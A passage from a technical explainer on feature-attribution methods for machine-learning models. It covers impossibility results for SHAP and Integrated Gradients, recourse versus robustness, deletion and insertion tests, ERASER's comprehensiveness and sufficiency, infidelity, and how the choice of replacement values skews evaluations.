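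In the spurious-feature task, the null hypothesis is that the score is flat near x, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user sees only the attribution and decides, perhaps with some randomness, whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of not rejecting it when the score is flat, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the score varies. Both equal 1 for a perfect test. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin that lands on "varies" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, whatever the model. Any such coin has a specificity of 1 minus its sensitivity, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing.

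Because they want a guarantee, both numbers are worst cases over all the models that the user might be facing. The theorem is that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any test that uses only its output,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Completeness is defined as before, except that it allows for a whole distribution of reference inputs X, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f(X). A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives feature j the same attribution it would give if f_j were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

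### A curve with the wrong sign

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Let f(x) = x² − x, with an input of x = 1 and a reference input that is equally likely to be +0.8 or −0.8. The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so a small increase in the feature raises the score.

The score at x = 1 is 0. At the two reference inputs it is −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore both give the feature a negative attribution, even though increasing it would raise the score.

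The linear lending model in the previous section had a similar conflict, since income got −20 although each extra thousand dollars added 2 points. A reader who knew the reference could still recover the slope in that case. The applicant earned 10 thousand dollars less than average, and −20 divided by −10 is 2. The same correction fails here because the input is 1 above the average reference, and dividing by 1 leaves the attribution with the wrong sign.

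The arithmetic is correct. The score at x = 1 is 0.64 below its average at the reference inputs, mostly because the curve is so high at −0.8, but that comparison has little to do with the slope at 1. If the reference were always +0.8, the attribution would be +0.16, which has the right sign. But for this curve and this input, every reference distribution with an average of 0 gives a negative attribution, equal to minus the average of X².

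Choosing references close to the input does not necessarily help either. If the references are 0.9 and 1.1 with equal probability, the attribution is −0.01, because the effects of increasing and decreasing the input nearly cancel, leaving only the effect of the function's curvature.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof generalises the following example. Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 1, the reference input is 0, and we care about the model's behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1. The score rises through that range with a slope of 1 and is 0 at x = 1. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0), which is −f(0). We can draw a straight line from the curve's left end at 0.9 to any height at 0 without changing the curve near the input. The attribution is +5 if the line ends at −5, −5 if it ends at +5, and zero if it ends at 0, although in all three cases the score depends on the feature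 in the same way throughout the range we care about.

The same construction works with a curve that is flat or falling near 1, so every attribution is compatible with every kind of local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a sum of one-feature functions the attribution of feature j depends only on f_j, which we can redraw as before.

The proof uses two models with the same attribution, one that is flat near the input and one that varies there. A test that receives only the attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both models, so its worst-case sensitivity is at most q and its worst-case specificity is at most 1 − q.

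The argument requires the class of possible models to include functions made of joined straight pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. It also requires the reference inputs to fall outside the range of interest at least sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to redraw.

### Trained networks

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that misleading models exist within a rich class, not that training tends to produce them, and few developers deliberately build networks that SHAP will misrepresent. If trained networks were mostly well behaved, the lack of a guarantee might not matter much in practice.

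The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues weaken this reply. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data, then compared the attributions for various features with how each trained network actually behaved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients produced combinations of sensitivity and specificity close to those expected from random guessing. Examples include the recourse task on a table of wine-quality measurements and the spurious-feature task on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

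They also plotted plain accuracy, which can make a method look better than it is. If the score rises with the feature in 80% of cases, a user who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at the attribution. Some of the tests exceeded 50% accuracy for this kind of reason but did no better than guessing.

So the failure also occurs outside curves constructed for a proof. But both tasks concern the model's behaviour near the input, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with references that may be far away. The theorem does not address how an applicant's score differs from the average score, or how one might divide that difference among the features.

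### Recourse against robustness

It is possible for a method that is neither complete nor linear to always point a refused applicant in a useful direction. But people often also want a method to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input should not make the attribution change sharply. Two nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can have both properties for every model.

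Their definition of useful advice is lenient. A user can change their input by at most a distance δ and is satisfied if the result is good enough, for instance if the score rises by at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution always points in the direction of a reachable input that satisfies the user. It can point to any such input, and its length doesn't matter. If no such input exists, the attribution can be anything.

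The conflict arises even for f(x) = x². Suppose that users want to raise the score by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. A user at x can succeed by moving right if (x + 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≥ −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works if x ≤ 0.75. Users below −0.75 therefore need a negative attribution and users above 0.75 need a positive one, while either sign works for users in between. A robust attribution cannot jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A user at that point gets no direction, although moving either way would have worked.

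SmoothGrad's attribution for x², for example, is 2x, which is right almost everywhere but useless at x = 0. Integrated Gradients can do worse. Fokkema and colleagues consider f(x) = e^(−x²), a bump centred on zero, with a reference input of 0 and users who want to lower their score. For a user at x = 3 who can move by at most 2, the attribution is about −1. If the user reads this as a direction, they will move left, which raises their score. The attribution correctly describes the drop from the reference score of 1 to nearly 0, and it is not guaranteed to give a direction, but a person who has just been refused something is quite likely to read it as one.

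Another of their examples is an automated check on profile pictures. It computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. Darkening the background of one rejected picture would have solved the problem, but every method produced a flat map. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and one version of LIME gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and another version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. Following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged.

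If a method can't have both properties, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since the purpose is to provide recourse. Counterfactual explanations provide recourse without robustness. They report the nearest input that would get the desired decision, so they always provide recourse when it is within reach, but they can change abruptly where two different inputs are equally near. For example, if a model accepts everything outside a circle, a user at the exact centre is equally near to acceptance in every direction, and users just to either side of the centre get opposite advice.

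One way to avoid the conflict is to give users the whole set of directions that work, which can change gradually even where a single best direction cannot. The conflict also disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), because the nearest accepted input is then always unique. Linear models meet this condition, but most useful models probably don't.

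It is also debatable whether robustness is always desirable. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) argues that if the model itself changes abruptly, a faithful attribution should too, and that a smooth one would describe what the user expects instead of what the model does.

A different kind of instability appears when the input stays the same but the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. The instability comes from correlation between features. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run may rely on income and the next on the ratio, so no fixed ranking of the two can be right about both models. Averaging attributions over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but it ranks interchangeable features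 as tied. This instability limits what an attribution can show about the data or the next version of the model, though each ranking may still be correct about the model it came from.

### How local is local?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to gradients, which do show how a model will respond to very small changes in a feature. If the slope is positive, the score rises with the feature for some distance around the input. Potyka and colleagues show that this is the strongest guarantee available for differentiable classifiers on continuous data. Any method that always gives the correct signs near the input must give the same signs as the gradient.

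However, the distance over which the gradient's sign correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls depends on the input. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector that computes 1/(1 + e^(−x²)), so its output is high when x is far from zero in either direction. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56. Increasing x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but increasing x further to 1 raises it to 0.73, so no single sign predicts both changes. The closer the input is to zero, the shorter the distance over which the sign is correct. The gradient alone isn't enough to determine that distance.

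One needs to know something else about the model, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) try to work out what in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider a user who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model might be doing on other inputs. Specifically, the functions compatible with both the output and the explanation must, as a set, be less able to fit random labels than the functions compatible with the output alone.

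If the user knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine the whole model. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is not informative, because almost any differentiable function can be given the same gradient at that input by changing its values only in a tiny region around it. The gradient is also uninformative when a model is almost linear but has tiny, steep ripples, because it describes a ripple rather than the model's overall slope.

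Gradients become informative if the model's slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly. The slope of the x² − x curve, for example, changes by 2 for each unit of x, so a slope of +1 at x = 1 guarantees that the score is rising everywhere within 0.5 of the input, and the curve does turn at x = 0.5. A developer who cannot promise slow change for the whole model could instead attest that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the applicant's data. Günther and colleagues prove that this is enough if the model's slopes are also bounded.

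SHAP uses inputs far from the one it explains, but it compresses what it gets from them into a few numbers. With 10 features, there are 1,023 averages of the model's output, one for each way of averaging out some of the features, and SHAP reports 10 combinations of them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, though it is for trees with a depth limit.

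They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This seems too strong. By their criterion, SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature decision trees of unlimited depth, where it correctly reports how far each feature's contribution lies above or below its average. An applicant could reasonably want to know that, even if it does not help predict the model's output for anyone else. Their result is better evidence against using such numbers to forecast the model's behaviour, which Bilodeau and colleagues also argued against.

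### Asking the model directly

Someone who can state exactly what they want to know can often find out by running the model. For example, to learn whether an applicant's score would rise with income, they can enter the same application with several higher incomes and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is clear, this simple approach can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

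They also give it a guarantee. In the spurious-feature task, run the model n times with the feature set to random values within δ of its real value, and conclude that the feature matters if any output differs. When the score is flat, every output is the same, so the test never raises a false alarm and its specificity is 1. When the score varies, each run has some chance p of revealing it, and the sensitivity is

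1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, 20 runs miss the variation about 1% of the time. If p is 0.05, it takes about 90 runs to do as well. The value of p is larger for bigger variations, and smaller for wider ranges and for models whose output can change more steeply. Without some limit on steepness, the score could be flat except for a spike so narrow that no reasonable number of runs would find it. So this guarantee also depends on an assumption about the model, much like the one that makes gradients informative.

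Questions about many features at once require more model runs. Trying just three values for each of 10 features, in every combination, takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. An exact Shapley calculation with 10 features and a single reference input needs only 1,024, so direct queries do not always take fewer runs.

Direct queries also answer only the questions someone thinks to ask. A developer who never thought of watermarks won't test for them, whereas a heat map might draw attention to one. The inputs also need care. Raising an applicant's income without changing the debt-to-income ratio implies that the applicant also took on more debt, which is probably not what the applicant meant to ask about.

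The applicant usually can't run the lender's model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who can get only decisions and the explanations that came with them. They can pool these to check whether the explanations are consistent with one another, but even that can be difficult because of the number of queries needed.

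## How do deletion and insertion tests work?

The usual way to check an attribution is to run the model on altered inputs. A deletion test removes features from the input, from highest attribution to lowest, and measures how fast the model's score falls. An insertion test starts with an emptied input, puts the features back in the same order and measures how fast the score rises. If the features with the highest attributions are the ones the model relies on, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Both tests need only the model's outputs, so they can compare methods as different as Grad-CAM and LIME.

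### The procedure

For a photograph, the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues has five steps.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the whole photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero, run the model again and record the probability of the same class.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole picture is black.
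5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability collapsed early, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores N pixels at a time until the original is back. It is also scored by the area under the curve, but higher is better. The class stays fixed throughout, so the curve still shows the probability of "goldfish" even if the model gives "orange" a higher probability once the goldfish is half erased.

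The choice of N determines how many times the model must run. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs after the initial one, while removing 224 at a time takes 224.

In symbols, let S_k be the k features with the highest attributions. The two curves are

D(k) = f(x with the features in S_k replaced)

I(k) = f(x with all features outside S_k replaced)

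With d features, removed one at a time, the trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and gives the area

A_del = (1/d) · [½D(0) + D(1) + … + D(d−1) + ½D(d)]

The insertion area A_ins has the same formula with I in place of D.

### Four features

Suppose a model computes f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.15x₃ + 0.05x₄, every feature is 1 in the input, and removed features are set to 0. The correct ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. Removing the features in that order lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and finally 0. By the trapezoidal rule, the area under the deletion curve is ¼ · (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.3125.

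| Features removed or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Deletion, reverse order | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6875 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3125 |

No ranking of these features can get a deletion area below 0.3125, but if the model relied on x₁ alone, the best possible area would be 0.125. An area therefore means little unless it is compared with that of another ranking on the same input. The natural control is a random ranking, which averages 0.5 on both tests here because the areas for any order and its reverse add up to 1.

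For either order in the table, the deletion and insertion areas also add up to 1. After two steps in the correct order, the deletion test has removed x₁ and x₂, leaving a score of 0.2, and the insertion test has restored only those two, giving 0.8. These scores add up to the full score of 1 because the model sums separate contributions, and the same holds at every step. For any additive model, if both tests use the same replacement, the areas sum to f(x) + f(x′), where x′ is the fully replaced input. This sum is 1 when the score runs from 0 to 1. Since the sum is fixed, the second test adds no information.

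Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state the rule without requiring an additive model, but they define the deletion curve differently. They remove the least important features first and plot one minus the score, so their deletion curve passes through the same altered inputs as the insertion curve, in reverse order. With the usual definition, interactions between features break the rule. For the AND function, the deletion scores are 1, 0, 0 and the insertion scores are 0, 0, 1, so both areas are 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. For OR, both areas are 0.75 and the sum is 1.5.

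### From flipped pixels to areas

The procedure grew out of pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues used in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They took black-and-white images of handwritten digits, switched pixels to the other colour in the order of their scores, and tracked how the classifier's predictions changed. They also tested negative scores by computing which pixels in an image of a 3 counted against the class "8" and flipping those. Partway through, the classifier identified some of the 3s as 8s. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

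Colour photographs have no opposite colour to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced whole squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square. They averaged the fall in the score over the first L squares and over all images, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

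AOPC = the average over images of (1/(L+1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x) − f(x with the first k squares replaced)]

A higher value is better because the formula averages the fall in the score, not the score that remains. For the four-feature model with L = 4, it gives 0.65 for the correct order and 0.35 for the reverse. These values differ slightly from one minus the deletion area because the formula gives the end points full weight. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, because they cared mainly about the highest-ranked regions. The order of the remaining 84% therefore did not affect the result.

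Samek and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation, gradients and an older method called deconvolution with a random order on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Relevance propagation did best on all three. On one collection, gradients did worse than the random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

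Other researchers also remove features in the opposite order, from least to most relevant. The score should then stay high for as long as possible. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) use the area between the two curves, with extra weight on the early steps. Without the extra weight, the correct order in the four-feature example gets 0.6875 − 0.3125 = 0.375. If the replacement is the same, removing the least relevant features first produces the same inputs as insertion, so this unweighted area also equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. Møller and colleagues use that difference as their main measure, though with separate replacements for the two tests.

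When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion in 2018, they reported these average areas for photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection:

| Model and test | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.142 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.727 | 0.694 | 0.677 | 0.662 |
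| VGG16, insertion | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.615 | 0.592 |

Their own method, RISE, came first in every row. The insertion values are better for ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and so better, deletion areas on VGG16. This contradicts part of their remark that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. A likely reason for the lower deletion areas is that VGG16 gives lower probabilities to begin with, which lowers both curves. Areas for different models are therefore hard to compare, even when the photographs are the same.

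### A constant for deletion, a blur for insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant in the deletion test but start the insertion test from a blurred photograph. They use the blur because restoring pixels to a blank canvas creates sharp edges that can look like an object, as when a classifier takes an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring hides most of the fine detail without creating such strong edges. They add that the blur gave higher insertion scores for every method, but this is a weaker reason because higher scores do not show that the test has become more accurate.

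The deletion test aims to make the classifier fail to recognise the object as soon as possible. Blurring a small region does little to achieve this, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and from the rough colours and shapes that survive the blur. Replacing the region with a constant value removes those colours and shapes too.

As a result, the area under one curve no longer determines the area under the other, even for an additive model. The deletion curve ends at the model's score for a blank picture, while the insertion curve begins at its score for a blurred one, and the pictures in between also differ. A ranking can do well on one test and poorly on the other partly because the tests replace missing pixels differently.

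### Testing a rationale

For text, researchers often test a single rationale instead of a whole ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two measures of faithfulness that do not use those marks. For a rationale R,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

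Here f is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts for the full text. Comprehensiveness is how much f falls when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much f falls when everything else is deleted, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the probability drops to 0.3 without the rationale and to 0.8 with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1.

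Sufficiency can be negative. If the rationale alone gets 0.95, because it leaves out the reviewer's complaints, sufficiency is −0.05, which counts as better than a perfect score of 0. Subhash and colleagues define both measures with absolute values, so this case would score 0.05, slightly worse than perfect. Published numbers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

When the rationale comes from an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues avoid having to choose a single length for it by averaging each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The top 1% is about 48 tokens in their dataset of medical articles, which average 4,761 tokens, but even the top 10% is only one or two tokens in their dataset of short sentence pairs, which average 16. The average over lengths is a coarse version of the deletion and insertion curves, with five points on each.

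For an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to f(x) − f(x′), so either one determines the other. In the four-feature example, the rationale {x₁, x₂} has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.2. With interactions they can come apart completely, as the rationale {x₁} shows for three functions of two features:

| Function at (1, 1) | Comprehensiveness of {x₁} | Sufficiency of {x₁} | Deletion area | Insertion area |
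|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For OR, x₁ alone keeps the score at 1, so sufficiency is perfect. Deleting x₁ leaves the score unchanged because x₂ is still there, so comprehensiveness is the worst possible. For AND, deleting x₁ drops the score to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect, but sufficiency is the worst possible because x₁ alone also gives a score of 0.

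Yet {x₁} is as good a rationale as one feature can be in all three cases, because the two features are interchangeable. The differences between the rows come entirely from the model. No ranking could have changed the deletion area for the AND-like prediction or the OR-like one, so the gap between those areas does not show that the method explained the AND-like prediction better. This is another reason to compare each attribution with a random ranking on the same input. The tests do, however, distinguish three functions to which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical attributions, so they can reveal an interaction that the attributions do not show.

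The same two functions, OR and AND, complicate the usual readings of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues intend comprehensiveness to show whether the rationale includes all the features the prediction needed. Subhash and colleagues use comprehensiveness to check for false positives (features in the rationale that do not matter) and sufficiency to check for false negatives (important features the rationale leaves out). For OR, zero comprehensiveness would make x₁ a false positive, which seems wrong because x₁ can produce the whole score by itself. It is more natural to say, as DeYoung and colleagues would, that the rationale missed x₂. But their reading fails for AND, where comprehensiveness is perfect even though the rationale omits x₂, which the prediction also needed. Both readings work well when features contribute separately, because every irrelevant word in a rationale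 of fixed length takes the place of a relevant one.

### Predicting the size of the fall

Deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order of the attributions. In the four-feature example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003) get the same areas. Both also add up to 1, so completeness doesn't distinguish them either. But someone who read the second list would believe that x₁ contributed nearly all of the total, when it contributed half.

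Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that does depend on size. Let I be a random change to the input, so that the altered input is x − I. The attribution predicts a fall in the score of I₁φ₁ + … + I_dφ_d, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = the average over I of [Σ_i I_i·φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

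Lower infidelity is better. Suppose that the perturbation I sets one of the four features to zero, each with equal probability. The correct attributions predict every fall in the model's output exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The second list predicts a fall of 0.97 for x₁ when the real fall is 0.5, and its other predictions are too small, so its infidelity is about 0.08.

The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so the attribution must be a slope. An attribution that is already a contribution has to be rescaled first. In the earlier lending example, replacing an income of $50,000 with the average of $60,000 makes I equal to −10, in thousands. Multiplying this by the gradient of 2 gives −20. Because the formula predicts the fall in the output, this correctly predicts a rise of 20 points. The Integrated Gradients attribution was −20, and using it without rescaling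 would give −10 × −20, a predicted fall of 200 points.

Infidelity also depends on which changes to the input are tested, and Yeh and colleagues show that this choice determines which attribution method has the least infidelity. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient. For setting one feature at a time to zero, the best method is occlusion, after the same kind of rescaling. For random subsets of features, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, the best attribution is the Shapley value. In general, the best attribution is the least-squares fit of the score's changes to the input's changes. Low infidelity is therefore evidence that an attribution predicts the effects of the changes tested, but it may be weak evidence about other changes. For images, Yeh and colleagues preferred to remove whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses little information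 when their neighbours remain.

When features interact, even the best attribution may have an infidelity above zero. Suppose the changes for the AND function are removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both, with equal probability. The function's output falls by 1 in every case, but φ₁, φ₂ and φ₁ + φ₂ cannot all equal 1. The best attribution is (2/3, 2/3), with an infidelity of 1/9. So a poor infidelity score can come from a bad attribution or from a model that no list of one number per feature can describe well.

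Sampling random changes also takes many model runs. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 runs per skin-lesion photograph to estimate infidelity, compared with 40 for a removal test of 20 steps in each direction. With fewer samples, random error made it difficult to tell the attribution methods apart. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, falls between tests that use only the order of the attributions and those that use their exact sizes. Shanklin and colleagues describe it as replacing random subsets of features and correlating the fall in the score with the sum of each subset's attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, but changing their relative sizes can affect it.

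### When the replacement is larger than the feature

The removal tests assume that removing a feature with a high attribution will lower the score, but a gradient only measures how the score responds to a small change in the feature. In the lending example, the score rises with income, so income's gradient is positive, and if it is also the largest, income ranks first. The deletion test then replaces the applicant's income with the higher average, which raises the score by 20 points. The deletion curve therefore goes up at its first step, and the gradient gets a bad result even though its attribution is correct.

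Iselborn and colleagues found this effect on linear models, where the gradient fully describes how the score responds to every feature. In their removal test, the gradient did about as well as random numbers. They propose multiplying each change in the score by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the feature, so that a rise in the score counts in the gradient's favour when the gradient predicted a rise. With this correction, the gradient did much better than the other methods on linear models, but on their loan data an approximation to Shapley values often did worse than random numbers. The correction changed what the test measures, from how the input differs from the replacement to how the score responds near the input, rather than making the test neutral.

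### Rankings that cannot be right at every length

A ranking also assumes that the best set of k features is part of the best set of k + 1. Møller and colleagues call this monotonicity. If T_k is the set of k features that keeps the score highest when one replaces all the others, the condition is

T_k ⊂ T_{k+1} for every k

They prove that when it holds, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best set at every length.

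A simple model can violate the condition. Suppose a review contains the words "enjoyable", "must" and "see", and the model gives it a score of 0.6 for "enjoyable" alone and 1 whenever "must" and "see" are both present. The best single word is "enjoyable" but the best pair is "must" and "see", so no ranking can have the best word first and the best pair as its first two words.

The two tests then favour different rankings, even when both use the same replacement. In the insertion test, rankings that begin with "enjoyable" have an area of 0.57, which is better than the 0.50 for "must", "see", "enjoyable". In the deletion test, "must", "enjoyable", "see" has the best possible area, 0.37, because removing "must" breaks the pair and removing "enjoyable" then takes away the rest of the score. The same ranking also has an insertion area of 0.37, which is the worst possible.

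Møller and colleagues call monotonicity "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, and point out that anyone who draws a single heat map assumes it. Without monotonicity, finding the most important word and finding the two most important words may require different maps.

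## How much does the result depend on what replaces a removed feature?

Suppose a model computes f = 2x₁ + x₂, so an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 scores 5. If a deletion test replaces removed features with zeros, removing x₁ lowers the score by 2 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3, so x₂ looks more important. If the test instead replaces each removed feature with its average in the data, say 0 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, removing x₁ still lowers the score by 2, but removing x₂ lowers it by only 0.5. Now x₁ looks more important, though the model and input are the same.

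The replacement also decides which attribution method does better. The gradient is (2, 1), so it ranks x₁ first. Gradient times input is (2, 3), so it ranks x₂ first. A lower deletion area is better:

| Method | Ranking | Deletion area with zeros | Deletion area with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₁, x₂ | 2.75 | 3.375 |
| Gradient times input | x₂, x₁ | 2.25 | 4.125 |

In any linear model with weights w_i, replacing feature i with the value r_i lowers the score by

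w_i · (x_i − r_i)

and the best deletion ranking sorts the features by this amount. Someone who can choose the r_i freely can make any ranking come out best, as long as no weight is zero. Integrated Gradients with r as its reference input gives exactly these amounts, so on a linear model no method can beat it in a test whose replacement matches its reference. A comparison that blacks out pixels may therefore favour methods that already use black as their reference.

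### Which method wins on a linear model

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) work out the best attribution methods for two ways of replacing removed features. When the replacement is zero, the best ranking sorts features by weight times value. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients (with a zero reference) all produce that ranking on a linear model.

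Their second result uses a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. They state that the gradient and SmoothGrad get the lowest deletion area in this test, but they have the order reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it raises the score by half the feature's weight on average. In the example above, noise on x₁ raises the score from 5 to 6 on average, and noise on x₂ raises it to 5.5. The gradient's ranking starts with the largest weight, so it gives the highest area, which is the worst result, and the reverse ranking gives the lowest. If the noise averaged zero, every ranking would tie on average.

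Their broader point still holds after the correction. The result depends only on the weights when noise is added, but it also depends on the feature values when features are replaced with zeros, so different rankings score best on the two tests.

### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tried deletion on ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across their experiments they used 11 replacements. Some were single colours, such as black or the dataset's average colour, and some were random noise. Others shuffled the removed pixels or scrambled part of the picture's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed a lot from one replacement to another, so a researcher who picked the replacement after seeing the results could favour almost any method.

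Insertion seemed more stable than deletion, since the order of the methods stayed much the same across 14,000 explanations, whatever replaced the removed features. But Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. For each altered picture, they measured how far the network's internal representation was from that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from pictures far from the training data, whereas most of the area under the deletion curve came from pictures close to it.

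The difference makes sense given when each curve is high. A deletion curve is high at the start, when nearly all of the photograph is still there. A good insertion curve climbs early, so most of its area comes from pictures that are still largely replacement. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rewards whichever method gets the network past these unfamiliar pictures in the fewest steps. That would explain the stable rankings, though their evidence for it is indirect. On a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, the insertion rankings were somewhat less stable, and the deletion rankings were as unreliable as on ResNet50.

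They want a replacement to remove the information in the pixels and leave a picture similar to the network's training data. None of the existing replacements did both. Those that lowered the network's logits the most also moved the pictures furthest from the training data. Most of the replacements weren't even neutral, since the network confidently assigned classes to pictures containing only the replacement.

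### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

Critics usually complain that out-of-distribution inputs leave the cause of a fall in the score unclear. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this complaint too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed that model's output, though a different model trained on such inputs might have responded differently.

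Hase and colleagues themselves object to inputs unlike the training data because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data about each feature. The model had nothing to learn from for such inputs, so its output on them depends heavily on its random initial weights, the order of its training examples and its designers' choices. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on these outputs "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations don't convey what people think they convey.

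They give the example of BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. BERT has a MASK token that stands for a hidden word. If a test replaces the only word with MASK, the input is always a lone MASK, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first happens to give the lone MASK 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2. The attribution for "superb" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, even though both may have learned the same thing about the word.

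This argument seems right if the goal is to find out what a model has learned, but it is weaker if the goal is to predict how the model will behave on unusual inputs. For example, if mud might cover part of a car's camera, it is worth measuring how the model responds to a dark patch, whatever causes that response.

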